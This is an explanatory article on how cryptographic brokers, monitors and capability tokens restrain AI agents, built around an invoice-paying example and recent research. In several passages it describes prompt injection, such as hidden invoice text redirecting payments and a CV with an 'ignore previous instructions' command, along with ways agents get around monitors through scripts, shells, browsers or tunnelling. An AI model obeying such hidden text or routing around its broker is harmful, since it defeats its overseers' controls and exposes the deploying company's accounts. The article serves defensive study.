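# How cryptographic brokers control the actions of AI agents, and what they leave uncontrolled

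## Why an agent's permissions are checked outside the agent

A cryptographic broker for AI agents is a program that stands between an agent and the services it works with, such as a bank, a mail server or a cloud account. The broker checks each of the agent's requests against signed permissions and, if the request passes, carries it out with keys that the agent never holds. This design applies an idea from computer security dating from the early 1970s, that a program that may misbehave should not enforce its own limits. Such designs have become common. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for agents in industrial maintenance, calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant pattern of defence. A deterministic policy always gives the same verdict on the same request in the same circumstances, which nobody can promise of a language model.

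### From model output to a payment

An AI agent consists of a language model and an agent framework, such as OpenClaw or LangChain, which is the software that turns the model's output into actions. The model produces only text. To request an action, it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed structure that names an operation and gives its parameters (Muruaga, *Bounded Agents*, 2026). The framework reads the call, runs the matching function on the same machine or at a remote service, and adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model receives as input. The model then produces its next output, and the loop continues until the task ends. The sequence of calls is not fixed in advance, because it depends on what the context contains, including documents that strangers wrote.

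A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox and may pay suppliers on an approved list, up to 500 euros each. When a paper merchant on the list sends an invoice for 480 euros, the model produces a call such as `pay(supplier="S-114", amount=480.00, invoice="2207")`. The bank accepts the payment only if the request includes a credential. Here that is an API key, a long secret string that the bank treats as proof that the caller may use the account. In the simplest setup, the key is stored in a file that the agent can read.

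*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent in that position can both use the key and reveal it. The key works for whoever holds it, and a model that has the key in its context can copy it into an email, a log entry or the parameters of an unrelated tool call. A thief can then call the bank directly and bypass the 500-euro limit. The limit was weak even before the theft, because the bank checks the key and the balance but doesn't have the approved list.

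The company could write "never pay more than 500 euros" into the agent's instructions, as many deployments do. Muruaga objects that a model can ignore such an instruction and that other text can override it. A rule in a prompt is part of the model's input, so it makes some outputs less likely but does not rule any out.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in data an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. The paper merchant's invoice might contain an instruction to send 4,800 euros to a new account, written in white text on a white background, invisible to a person. The Record, a news site on computer security, gave the example of a CV with a hidden command to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

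The name suggests that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger's input becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that no such separation exists inside a language model. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's conclusion that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". Training and filters can make it rarer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing the impact of the attacks that still occur, and reconsidering the use of a language model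 where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The agency proposed to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase derives from Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write files there. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

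The user had no right to write that file, but got the compiler to write it using the compiler's own right. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. He could not find a faulty line of code; the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last counted, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

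The invoice agent has the same problem as the compiler. It holds the company's authority to pay, but the text naming the payee and amount comes from a supplier with no authority over the company's account. A careful programmer could in principle have kept the compiler's two authorities separate, but in a model's context the company's instructions and the supplier's text are tokens in a single sequence.

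Muruaga concludes that the damage from an injection depends on what the agent is authorized to do. An agent with no tool for sending messages outside the company cannot send documents out, whatever text enters its context. The same reasoning applies to mistakes. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes "harmful misoperation", in which an agent misreads a vague request, without any attacker involved, and deletes the wrong files or writes to the wrong people. A payment limit enforced outside the model blocks a payment of 4,800 whether the model misread 48.00 or obeyed a hidden instruction.

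### The reference monitor

The US Air Force met the general problem half a century ago. It wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs for it, and any of those users might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the answer of an expert panel. A *reference monitor* compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The panel took the concept from work by Butler Lampson and by Scott Graham and Peter Denning, and attached three requirements to any mechanism that implements it:

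- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a hostile program can alter gives no protection.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates this with being capable of proof.

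The requirement that the monitor be small came from experience with break-ins. Teams of testers had been attacking the systems of the day, and every attempt that the panel knew of had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have proved little, because another attack might still have worked. Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and intruders had already defeated it several times.

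Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the first requirement *complete mediation*, a term still used today. It means that the system must check every access to every object. They added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also advised designers to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. An approved-supplier list works this way, since a supplier nobody has considered won't be paid.

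Brokers for agents are claimed to have the same properties, but whether they do depends on how they are installed. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a program that checks an agent's calls to tools made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. ARM runs as a separate process, out of the model's reach, and applies four layers of fixed rules, any one of which can refuse a call. It provides complete mediation only if it is the only path to the tools. If the invoice agent also has a browser with a saved login for the bank's website, it can reach the bank without going through ARM, however good the checking code is. The claim to verifiability is also weaker than Anderson's requirement, because each layer can be analyzed and tested by itself, whereas Anderson wanted assurance that the analysis of the whole was complete.

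Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions: the system identifies its users correctly, nobody interferes with communications, and the hardware and premises are sound. Brokers use cryptography for identification and to protect communications.

### Access lists and capabilities

A monitor needs a record of who may do what. The record is like a table with a row for each principal (the person, organisation or agent on whose authority an action happens), a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access control list is one column, stored with the resource, such as a list of the principals that may use an account. The alternative is to give each principal the entries in its row as *capabilities*. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object it names.

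Access lists and capabilities look like the same information in a different order, and for a long time many specialists thought they were equivalent. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argued that they are not. Under an access list, a program names a resource, and the system separately checks whether the program may use it. The name can therefore come from one party and the authority from another. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because a user supplied the file's name and the compiler had permission to write to it. A capability combines the name with the authority. Under a capability system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have chosen the billing file without a capability for it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016)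 proved the difference in a formal model of programs.

Most brokers for agents use something looser than Hardy's capabilities, which existed inside one operating system that controlled how programs passed them on. A capability token that travels over a network is a signed statement of what its holder may do, to which resource, within which limits and until when. Any alteration invalidates the signature, but the holder can give a copy to anybody. Miller and colleagues examined an early design of this kind and rated its protection against confused deputies as better than an access list's but short of the best. For example, if the invoice agent holds a token for "any approved supplier, up to 500 euros", it still chooses the supplier, and a hidden line in an invoice can steer that choice. Restricting the token to one payment to supplier S-114 removes the choice, but somebody then has to issue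 a new token for every invoice.

### The cryptography that brokers use

Six terms suffice.

| Term | What it is | Use in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A short value computed from data of any length; in practice nobody can find other data with the same value | An approval can refer to one exact invoice file |
| Message authentication code | A value computed from a message and a secret key; anyone with the key can check it, and can also produce it | The broker recognises tokens that it issued itself |
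| Digital signature | A value that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check | The finance manager signs a permission that the broker can verify but cannot forge |
| Nonce | A value that the receiver accepts only once | Nobody can send yesterday's payment request again |
| Bearer token | A token that works for whoever holds it | A stolen copy pays as well as the original |
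| Proof of possession | A check that the sender of a token also holds the private key to which the token is bound | A stolen copy fails without the agent's private key |

Proof of possession prevents a thief from using a copied token, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who steers the agent with a hidden instruction, because the request then comes from the right agent with the right key.

### One invoice, without a broker and with one

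Without a broker, the framework puts the text of the merchant's invoice into the model's context. The model produces the tool call, the framework fetches the API key from the file, and the bank pays. Only the model compares the amount with 500 euros and the payee with the approved list. If the model follows the hidden line in the invoice, 4,800 euros go to a stranger, and the bank's records show a valid request from the company.

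With a broker the same invoice goes through more steps.

1. **Custody of the credential.** The company gives the bank key to the broker and closes all other routes to the account, including the saved browser login.
2. **Permission.** The finance manager signs a capability token: this agent may pay approved suppliers up to 500 euros per invoice until the end of the year. The token contains the agent's public key. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, it can derive a narrower token for it, a step known as attenuation.
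3. **Request.** The model produces the same tool call as before. The framework adds the token and a nonce, signs the request with the agent's private key and sends it to the broker.
4. **Check of the action.** The broker verifies the manager's signature, the expiry date, the proof of possession and the nonce. It then compares the amount with the limit and looks up the supplier. It takes the bank account number from the approved list and disregards any number in the invoice.
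5. **Approval.** Where the policy, the broker's set of rules, asks for more, a person or a further program issues a permit, a signed approval of this exact payment that works once.
6. **Execution.** The broker pays with the bank key, records the decision, and returns only the result to the agent.

The hidden line now achieves nothing, because 4,800 euros exceeds the limit and the stranger's account is not on the list. But the company now has to trust the broker. Whoever controls that program, or the machine it runs on, controls the account, so the broker becomes part of the *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly for any guarantee to hold.

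A valid signature on a permit shows that someone with a particular private key approved an exact set of bytes, here supplier S-114, 480.00 euros and invoice 2207. If anyone changes the amount to 490, verification fails. The signature does not show that the manager read the invoice, that the paper arrived, or that paying was wise.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an experiment with a file-management agent. A monitor outside the model rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and in 1,350 trials no file outside a token's scope was deleted. These results confirm that the monitor follows its rules, but they do not estimate how well it would withstand a new kind of attack. In 42 further trials the attack went through the deputy, and in 31 of them it caused files inside the permitted scope to be deleted.

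More careful rules narrow the gap but don't close it. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026) has a core with machine-checked proofs, but it cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into its policy, and if an attacker has altered the directory, it will follow its lookup rule correctly to a wrong address. The invoice agent's directory is the approved list, so if an attacker changes the merchant's account number there, the broker pays the thief even though every signature verifies. *Kairos* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the limited information available to a monitor. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the information behind it came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the principal intended, which nobody can fully write down beforehand. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions will therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.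 For example, a 480-euro invoice from an approved supplier for paper it never delivered passes all six steps, unless the person or program at the approval step knows that the paper never arrived.

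## Keeping credentials with the broker and closing other routes

In the invoice example, the company first gave the bank key to the broker and closed every other route to the account. Moving the key is easier than closing the other routes. CapSeal, the prototype by Jin and colleagues, shows in detail how to move it.

### One request through CapSeal

CapSeal's broker runs in its own process on the same machine as the agent. An adapter presents the broker to the agent as a set of ordinary Model Context Protocol tools. Behind the adapter, a request goes through six stages.

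1. The agent registers. Its process opens a session over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end, so the agent cannot pass itself off as another program.
2. The agent requests a capability. It states the action it wants to take, the secret that the action needs and the limits that should apply, such as POST requests to the bank's payments address. It refers to the secret by a label like `BANK_KEY` and never receives the value.
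3. The broker compares the request with its policy. It can grant the capability, refuse it or demand further approval. If it grants the capability, it returns a handle, a reference that works only in this session and expires.
4. The agent invokes the handle, adding the payment details, a sequence number, a nonce and a timestamp. The broker refuses if the session has ended, the handle has expired, the nonce is not new or the agent has used up its quota of calls.
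5. The broker executes the request. It checks the details against the capability's limits, adds the key, contacts the bank and strips any credential from the response before returning it.
6. The broker writes an audit record. Cryptography links the log's entries, so a later change to an old entry is detectable.

If the agent copies the handle into an email, the recipient cannot use it, because it works only for the process and session that obtained it. As with proof of possession, this restriction does not stop an attacker who steers the agent. The policy check in the third stage matters because the agent proposes its own limits, and Jin and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence what it proposes. A policy that granted whatever the agent asked for would protect the key but would not limit what the agent could do with it.

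The design also assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights on the machine. Someone with those rights could read the key from the broker's memory or replace the broker, so the broker could not control an invoice agent that runs as administrator.

### Narrowing an HTTP request

A simple way to hide a key from an agent is to use a forwarding proxy that adds the key to every request the agent sends. But the agent chooses where each request goes, so if it addressed one to an attacker's server, the proxy would send the key there.

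CapSeal allows only requests of a kind fixed in advance. The broker first checks the method, host and path against the capability. It then enforces a maximum size, permits only listed headers and rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies. Finally, it checks the body against a schema, which lists the allowed fields and their types. For the invoice agent, the capability could permit POST requests to `/payments` at the bank's address, with a body consisting of a supplier number, an amount and an invoice number. The broker would refuse a request to another host, or one whose body had an extra field for a new account number. Jin and colleagues give two different orders for checking the schema and inserting the key, but they state that if the body fails the check, the broker refuses the request before using the key.

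The schema restricts the form of a payment much more than its content. CapSeal's schemas use JSON Type Definition, a standard that can require the amount to be a number but has no keyword for a maximum. A schema that accepts a payment of 480 euros therefore also accepts one of 4,800, so the company has to put its 500-euro limit into a rule that checks the amount.

### Why the broker runs SSH commands itself

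SSH is the usual protocol for running commands on a remote server. The user proves their identity by signing login data with a private key. To protect the key, users often load it into a helper program that signs logins on request and never releases the key. A process with access to the helper cannot copy the key, but it can log in to every server that accepts the key. The signature does not limit the commands run after login.

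That is convenient for a trusted user, but for an agent that may follow hidden instructions, it amounts to holding the key for as long as the agent can reach the helper. With CapSeal, the agent therefore submits a command, and the broker logs in, runs it and returns the output, instead of signing a login for the agent. The capability fixes the server, the user name, the opening part of the command, the number of arguments and the size of the output. It also contains the server's expected public key. The broker compares this with the key the server presents before running anything, so it rejects an impostor that uses the right host name. People have to adapt existing workflows that rely on forwarding the helper's connection.

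### What the CapSeal tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used scripted prompts to try to make the agent reveal a secret or use it on a forbidden host, path or command. They also ran legitimate tasks.

In the HTTP runs, the key appeared in output visible to the agent in every trial with the baselines and in none with CapSeal. This confirms that the broker kept the key out of the agent's reach, as its design should ensure. The SSH leakage test doesn't distinguish CapSeal from the baselines, because neither baseline leaked an SSH key.

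The test of unauthorised use has the same weakness. CapSeal and both baselines had a rate of 0.000 under both HTTP and SSH. The attacks failed even against agents that held the credentials, so the result is no evidence that CapSeal's limits on hosts, paths and commands stopped anything. The 95 percent confidence interval extends to 0.037, which corresponds to about 100 trials. To show a benefit, a test would need attacks that succeed against the baselines. All legitimate tasks finished on all three systems.

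CapSeal adds little delay. Over 500 measured requests per system and protocol, the median HTTP request took 0.160 milliseconds directly and 0.309 milliseconds through CapSeal. For SSH commands over an open connection, CapSeal added 0.208 milliseconds to a median of 7.470 milliseconds. The tests used servers on the local machine and no language model. A broker elsewhere on the network would also add network round-trip time.

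### Proxy, short-lived token or borrowed key

Every request passes through CapSeal's broker. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares this arrangement with two others. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. The IETF lists it as an individual draft that no group has adopted. Its first version, dated 29 March 2026, was set to expire on 30 September 2026. Hartman does not appear to have renewed it, so it has probably lapsed.

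In the proxy arrangement, the agent never receives a real credential. The proxy works with any service, but it has to parse each service's request format, and it adds delay to every call. If the proxy fails, the agent's work stops.

In the second arrangement, the broker uses the long-lived credential to obtain a token that lasts seconds or minutes, and gives that token to the agent, which then calls the service directly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub issue such tokens. The third arrangement is for old services that accept only permanent keys. The broker gives the agent the real key and schedules its revocation. If the revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely. Hartman advises against this arrangement for anything new, and it contradicts the draft's opening statement that agents never hold real long-lived credentials.

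Hartman recommends short-lived tokens as the normal arrangement. They spare the company a bottleneck, but the broker checks only once, when it issues the token, and cannot check the calls that follow. If the bank's tokens can grant permission to make payments but cannot set a maximum amount, a token valid for sixty seconds would allow one or more payments of 4,800 euros. Hartman acknowledges that the precision of such tokens depends on the service that issues them. For the invoice agent, the proxy is therefore the better choice unless the bank can enforce the limit itself.

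A later draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), also keeps the underlying tokens away from agents. These are tokens from OAuth, a widely used standard for granting an application limited access to an account. The draft relies on existing formats and procedures, and expires on 29 January 2027.

All these designs collect credentials in one place. Hartman's main example of the danger is LiteLLM, a gateway through which thousands of companies send requests to language model providers. In March 2026 attackers inserted code into its published packages that stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and API keys from machines running the affected versions. Hartman cites an estimate that about 500,000 corporate identities were affected. He uses the case to argue for brokers, but LiteLLM also held keys for others. His draft reduces the exposure by splitting the broker into one part that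 decides on requests without access to credentials and another that delivers credentials without making decisions. The second part still holds the real credential in memory briefly each time it creates a token.

### Signing services that check the workflow

Companies already keep valuable keys in hardware security modules, protected devices that sign or decrypt on request without releasing the key. Cloud providers sell similar key management services. An agent that uses either cannot leak the key, but Jin and colleagues point out that these services assume the application sending the requests is trustworthy.

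According to *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the gap exists because the service verifies who is calling but has no information about which step of the workflow the call belongs to. If the bank accepts orders signed with the company's key, a steered agent with access to the signing service can obtain a valid signature on an order for 4,800 euros. As with the SSH helper, the attacker gets the signature even though the key stays secret.

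The Neural Cryptographic Services design lets an agent use keys and tools only for steps that a person authorised beforehand. A member of staff writes the workflow as a sequence of instructions, each with limits on its parameters, and signs the head of the sequence. Each instruction contains a hash of the next one, so a single signature fixes both the instructions and their order. While the agent works, a controller outside the model releases one instruction at a time. It allows a tool call only if the parameters fit the current instruction, and it releases the next instruction only after the required earlier steps have succeeded.

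For the invoice agent, the first instruction might permit reading the invoice, the second looking up the supplier, and the third paying that supplier up to 500 euros. A hidden line in the invoice could not make the agent skip the lookup. Weng and colleagues report attack success near zero on several test sets and acceptable completion of ordinary work. However, someone must know the steps in advance, and Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose tools and parameters as they go. The scheme fits paying invoices well, but not investigating why a server has failed.

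### Four places to put the check

Giving a broker sole custody of a key closes one route to an effect. Complete mediation, as Saltzer and Schroeder use the term, requires that no other route lead to the same effect. A company can place the check at four points between the model and the bank, and different information is available at each.

| Place of the check | What it can see | What it misses |
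|---|---|---|
| Adapter in the agent framework | The tool call, with named operation and parameters | Actions by scripts that the agent writes, or by code running inside the framework |
| Network gateway | Requests leaving the machine, and their content if the gateway can decrypt them | Changes to local files; traffic hidden in requests to permitted addresses |
| Operating system's input and output | File operations and network requests from every program | The purpose of an operation, where its data does not reveal it |
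| Target service | Every request that reaches the service | Effects elsewhere; misuse of another identity that the service accepts |

Actions are easiest to read in the agent's framework, where the invoice agent's `pay` call contains what the rule needs, under clear names. *Kairos*, whose monitor works at the operating system's boundary, lists the disadvantages of putting an adapter there. The adapter needs access to the framework's code, which excludes closed-source agents, and its developers have to re-establish the guarantee after each update. It also covers only the declared tools, so if one of them runs programs, a script can send the payment without producing a second tool call.

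Hartman prefers enforcement in the network, based on experience with cloud access security brokers, which stand between a company's staff and its cloud services. Firewall rules can block direct connections to the bank, and the company's name servers can direct the bank's address to the proxy, whether or not the agent cooperates. These controls are harder to combine with Hartman's preferred arrangement, in which the agent calls the service directly with a short-lived token, because the network has to let those calls through and a filter on the path has to verify that each contains a token from the broker. Hartman also expects some agents to tunnel through permitted addresses, so he advises companies to search the service's logs for calls without a matching broker record, which reveals a bypass after it has happened.

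The monitor in *Kairos* works at a lower level, checking file operations and network connections. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and its access to the working directory and the internet passes through software on the host. That software decrypts web traffic using a certificate installed in the virtual machine. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the monitor as the same kinds of operation. The checks add about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request. The guarantee assumes that the virtual machine has no other channel to the outside, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model's provider does not collude with the attacker. The last assumption is needed because the monitor lets traffic to the provider through.

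Broad coverage gives the monitor less information about what each action means. It handles a payment as a web request to some address, and has to work out whether the payment is legitimate from the request and from what the agent read earlier. Confinement also doesn't keep all credentials out of the agent's reach. The monitor doesn't control the virtual machine's own system files, which include credentials that the agent uses, so the agent can still read them.

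*Kairos* compares its monitor with other defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hidden instructions in the data. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, attacks succeeded in 47.0 percent of cases without a defence and 2.7 percent with the monitor. The monitored agent completed 85.1 percent of tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL, which works in the framework and turns the user's task into a program before the work starts, allowed only 0.2 percent of attacks but completed 38.0 percent of the tasks. These runs used an adapter for simulated tools instead of the virtual machine, so they measure how well each defence judges actions but do not test whether an agent could get around the boundary.

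### Making the target refuse everyone else

The company can also block other routes at the target system. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that requires a signed certificate for each change to a cloud system. Its deployment pattern is also useful with other brokers. In this pattern, agents have no standing permission to change anything, and the target accepts only the broker's identity and the temporary identities that the broker creates.

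On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the pattern starts with organisation-wide rules that deny high-risk changes to everyone except the broker. The permissions of the agent's own role are capped so that it can only submit proposals and read information. Only the broker can take on the roles that make changes, and it does so in short sessions, each tagged with the certificate's identifier and restricted to a particular action and resource. AWS cannot express some limits, such as a specific network port in a firewall rule, so requests with such limits have to pass through the broker's proxy, which reads their content.

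Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines, needs two layers of control. The agent's account can read and propose changes, but only the broker's account can create, alter or delete protected resources. Kubernetes also sends each change to a protected resource to a checking program before accepting it, and the program rejects any change that does not refer to a valid certificate in the broker's records.

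With these rules in force, the agent's choice of route matters much less. AWS refuses a script or plugin that contacts it directly, because the script or plugin has no identity that AWS accepts for the change. He and Yu note that an agent with standing credentials of its own can still bypass the broker and the approval that precedes it. A leaked temporary credential can also be used without the broker, but only within its limits and until it expires. The prototype's AWS sessions last 15 minutes, the shortest time the service allows, and its Kubernetes tokens last 60 seconds.

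The pattern protects against changes but leaves agents their read access, so an agent that can inspect a database's configuration can still disclose what it finds if it has a way to send messages. Emergency accounts for human operators also stay outside the broker and have their own authentication and audit.

A bank account is harder to close in this way than an AWS account. The company might persuade the bank to accept automated payments only with the broker's key. But the bank also has to let finance staff log in through a browser, and it would treat an agent using a clerk's open session as the clerk.

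### Shells and browsers

A shell runs whatever commands it receives as text. The framework lists it as one tool, but it gives the agent access to every program its account may run. An adapter can read the command. If the command starts a script that the agent just wrote, though, the command's text doesn't reveal what the script will do, and no checker can reliably work that out for arbitrary programs. A list of forbidden commands helps little, because a program can usually get the same effect with a different command or without running one.

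A shell also makes it harder to keep credentials away from the agent. The company may have moved the bank key to the broker but forgotten a copy in a backup script. Hartman says an agent might also find credentials in environment variables, configuration files and the memory of other applications on the same host. He adds that the risk of bypass remains on shared development machines that don't isolate programs from each other. An agent with a shell therefore needs a machine or container that holds no secrets and can reach the network only through the broker, and it must have no administrator rights outside that environment. The agent can then run any command inside, while the broker controls what leaves.

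After a login, the browser holds a session cookie, which is a bearer token. The framework can record clicks and keystrokes on a page, but it is hard to establish a payment's amount and payee from them with certainty. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can read the submitted form, but the bank designed that form for its own website and can change it at any time. A company could maintain rules for one bank's form, but it could hardly do so for every website an agent might visit.

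The safest setup for the invoice agent is a browser without saved logins, or no browser. If the bank requires a second factor for each payment, such as confirmation on the clerk's phone, an agent that has got into a session still cannot make a payment unless it can reach the phone.

### Measurements on OpenClaw-type agents

OpenClaw and similar agent platforms run continuously on the user's computer, with access to files, a shell, credentials and online services. Users extend them with "skills" from a public marketplace and with plugins, which run as code inside the framework's process. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such platforms with five language models each. OpenClaw was the reference. NemoClaw runs the framework and the tools under different user accounts. SeClaw adds many protections,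 including a sandbox, audits of skills and checks on input and output.

Each of the 15 combinations was tested on 406 hostile tasks in containers that reproduced a real installation. The tasks covered malicious extensions, tampering with the agent's stored memory or settings, credential leaks, and instructions hidden in documents. The agent's workspace contained marked credentials, and nine output channels were searched for them. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

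| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Average | 53.5 | 51.7 | 34.9 |

SeClaw lowered the average by 18.6 percentage points, but nearly all of the reduction came from the two GPT models. About one attack in five succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on every platform. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks through hidden instructions succeeded more often on SeClaw (71 percent) than on OpenClaw (58 percent). Niu and colleagues attribute part of this increase to SeClaw's structured tool calls. The model had left a credential out of a free-form message but entered it when the structured format had a field to fill.

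Malicious plugins succeeded in every trial on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, because their code ran inside the framework and never passed through the model or a tool call. They never succeeded on SeClaw because it does not load plugins that come with skills, a feature its users therefore lose. The average success rate of attacks through skills and plugins together fell from 68.0 to 24.8 percent, a much larger drop than in the other three categories. By contrast, SeClaw's protection for stored memory lowered the success rate of the attacks it targeted by about one percentage point.

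The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so their individual rates are a poor guide to how later models will behave. The plugin result depends on the architecture and should hold for any model on a platform that loads such code. It also shows that a plugin can avoid a check inside the framework, because both run in the same process.

The tests put the credentials where the agent could read them, so none of these results measure the effect of a broker. If a broker had held the credentials in a separate process, the agent could not have copied them into a message or a log. Keeping them there would have helped less in the tasks with hidden instructions. In many of those, the attacker wanted the agent to reverse a decision, such as by accepting what a document had rejected, which the agent could do without a credential.

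## Tokens that carry permission and narrow it as it is passed on

Because the broker holds the bank key, the invoice agent needs another way to show that it may make a payment. Agents also often hand parts of a task to other agents, some of which exist for only a few minutes, and the second agent should usually be able to do less than the first. A signed capability token suits this better than registering every agent in the broker's records, because the first agent can pass on part of its permission without going back to the finance manager.

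### What a token contains

A capability token must specify its issuer, the holder's public key, a tool, a resource, limits and an expiry time. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) defines a format that covers all six. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, like Hartman's document. Its 15 June 2026 version expires on 17 December. In this format, the finance manager's token might look like this, with keys replaced by descriptions and times in readable form.

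```json
{
  "jti": "token-1",
  "iss": "https://finance.example.com",
  "iat": "7 October 2026, 09:00",
  "exp": "31 December 2026, 23:59",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "public key of the invoice agent" },
  "del_depth": 0,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "pay": {
        "supplier": { "constraint_type": "one_of",
                      "values": ["S-114", "S-120", "S-131"] },
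        "amount":   { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 500 },
        "invoice":  { "constraint_type": "wildcard" }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`iss` identifies the issuer, `cnf` contains the holder's key, and `exp` gives the expiry time. The tool is `pay`, the resource is the supplier, and the limit is the range allowed for the amount. The two `del` fields record how many times holders have passed the permission on and how many times they may do so. The issuer signs the whole text.

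Once a tool has at least one restriction, the broker must refuse any call that omits a listed parameter or adds an unlisted one. A `pay` call with an extra field for a bank account therefore fails, as it did under CapSeal's schemas, and here the token can also set a maximum amount. Both ends of a range are optional, so the issuer has to include the minimum of zero, or a payment of minus 480 euros would satisfy the rule. The token's list of suppliers is fixed at signing, so if the company drops a supplier in November, the broker has to check the current list as well as the token.

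### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced a simple way to narrow a token in *Macaroons* (2014). It uses HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. Nobody can work back from such a code to the key. The broker chooses a secret key *k* and an identifier for the permission, and the code for each step serves as the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount at most 500")
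s2 = HMAC(s1, "supplier is S-114")
```

The broker computes `s0` and `s1` and gives the invoice agent the identifier, the first restriction and `s1`. The agent can add a restriction without help, because `s1` is all it needs to compute `s2`. It sends a second agent the identifier, both restrictions and `s2`, but does not share `s1`. When the second agent requests a payment, the broker recomputes the codes from *k* and the listed restrictions and compares the result with `s2`. It then checks the payment against every restriction.

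To remove the restriction to S-114, the second agent would have to present `s1`. It has only `s2`, and finding `s1` would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. If the agent changes 500 to 900 in the first restriction, the broker computes a different `s1`, so the resulting `s2` doesn't match the agent's. The agent can add "amount at most 900", but the limit of 500 still applies because the broker requires every restriction to hold.

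One weakness of macaroons is that a program needs the shared secret *k* to check them, and with *k* it can also create them. This is not a problem while one broker both issues and checks the company's tokens. If the bank also wanted to check them, the company would have to give it *k*, which would let the bank forge them. Another weakness is that a macaroon is a bearer token.

Sources disagree about what macaroons can express. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, considers their restrictions too simple for budgets or time limits, while Niyikiza describes them as free-form conditions that the target service evaluates. Niyikiza's description fits the construction better because HMAC accepts any text, so the possible restrictions depend on what the verifier can evaluate.

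### Chains signed with public keys

Digital signatures remove the need for a shared secret. In Niyikiza's format, the holder of a token writes a narrower one, puts the recipient's public key into it and signs it with the private key that matches the parent token's `cnf` field. The new token also contains a hash of its parent.

The verifier needs only the original issuer's public key. It uses that key to check the root token, takes the holder's key from the root token to check the next one, and continues to the end of the chain. It can do this without a network connection, and it cannot create tokens itself. The last holder also signs each call with its own private key as proof of possession.

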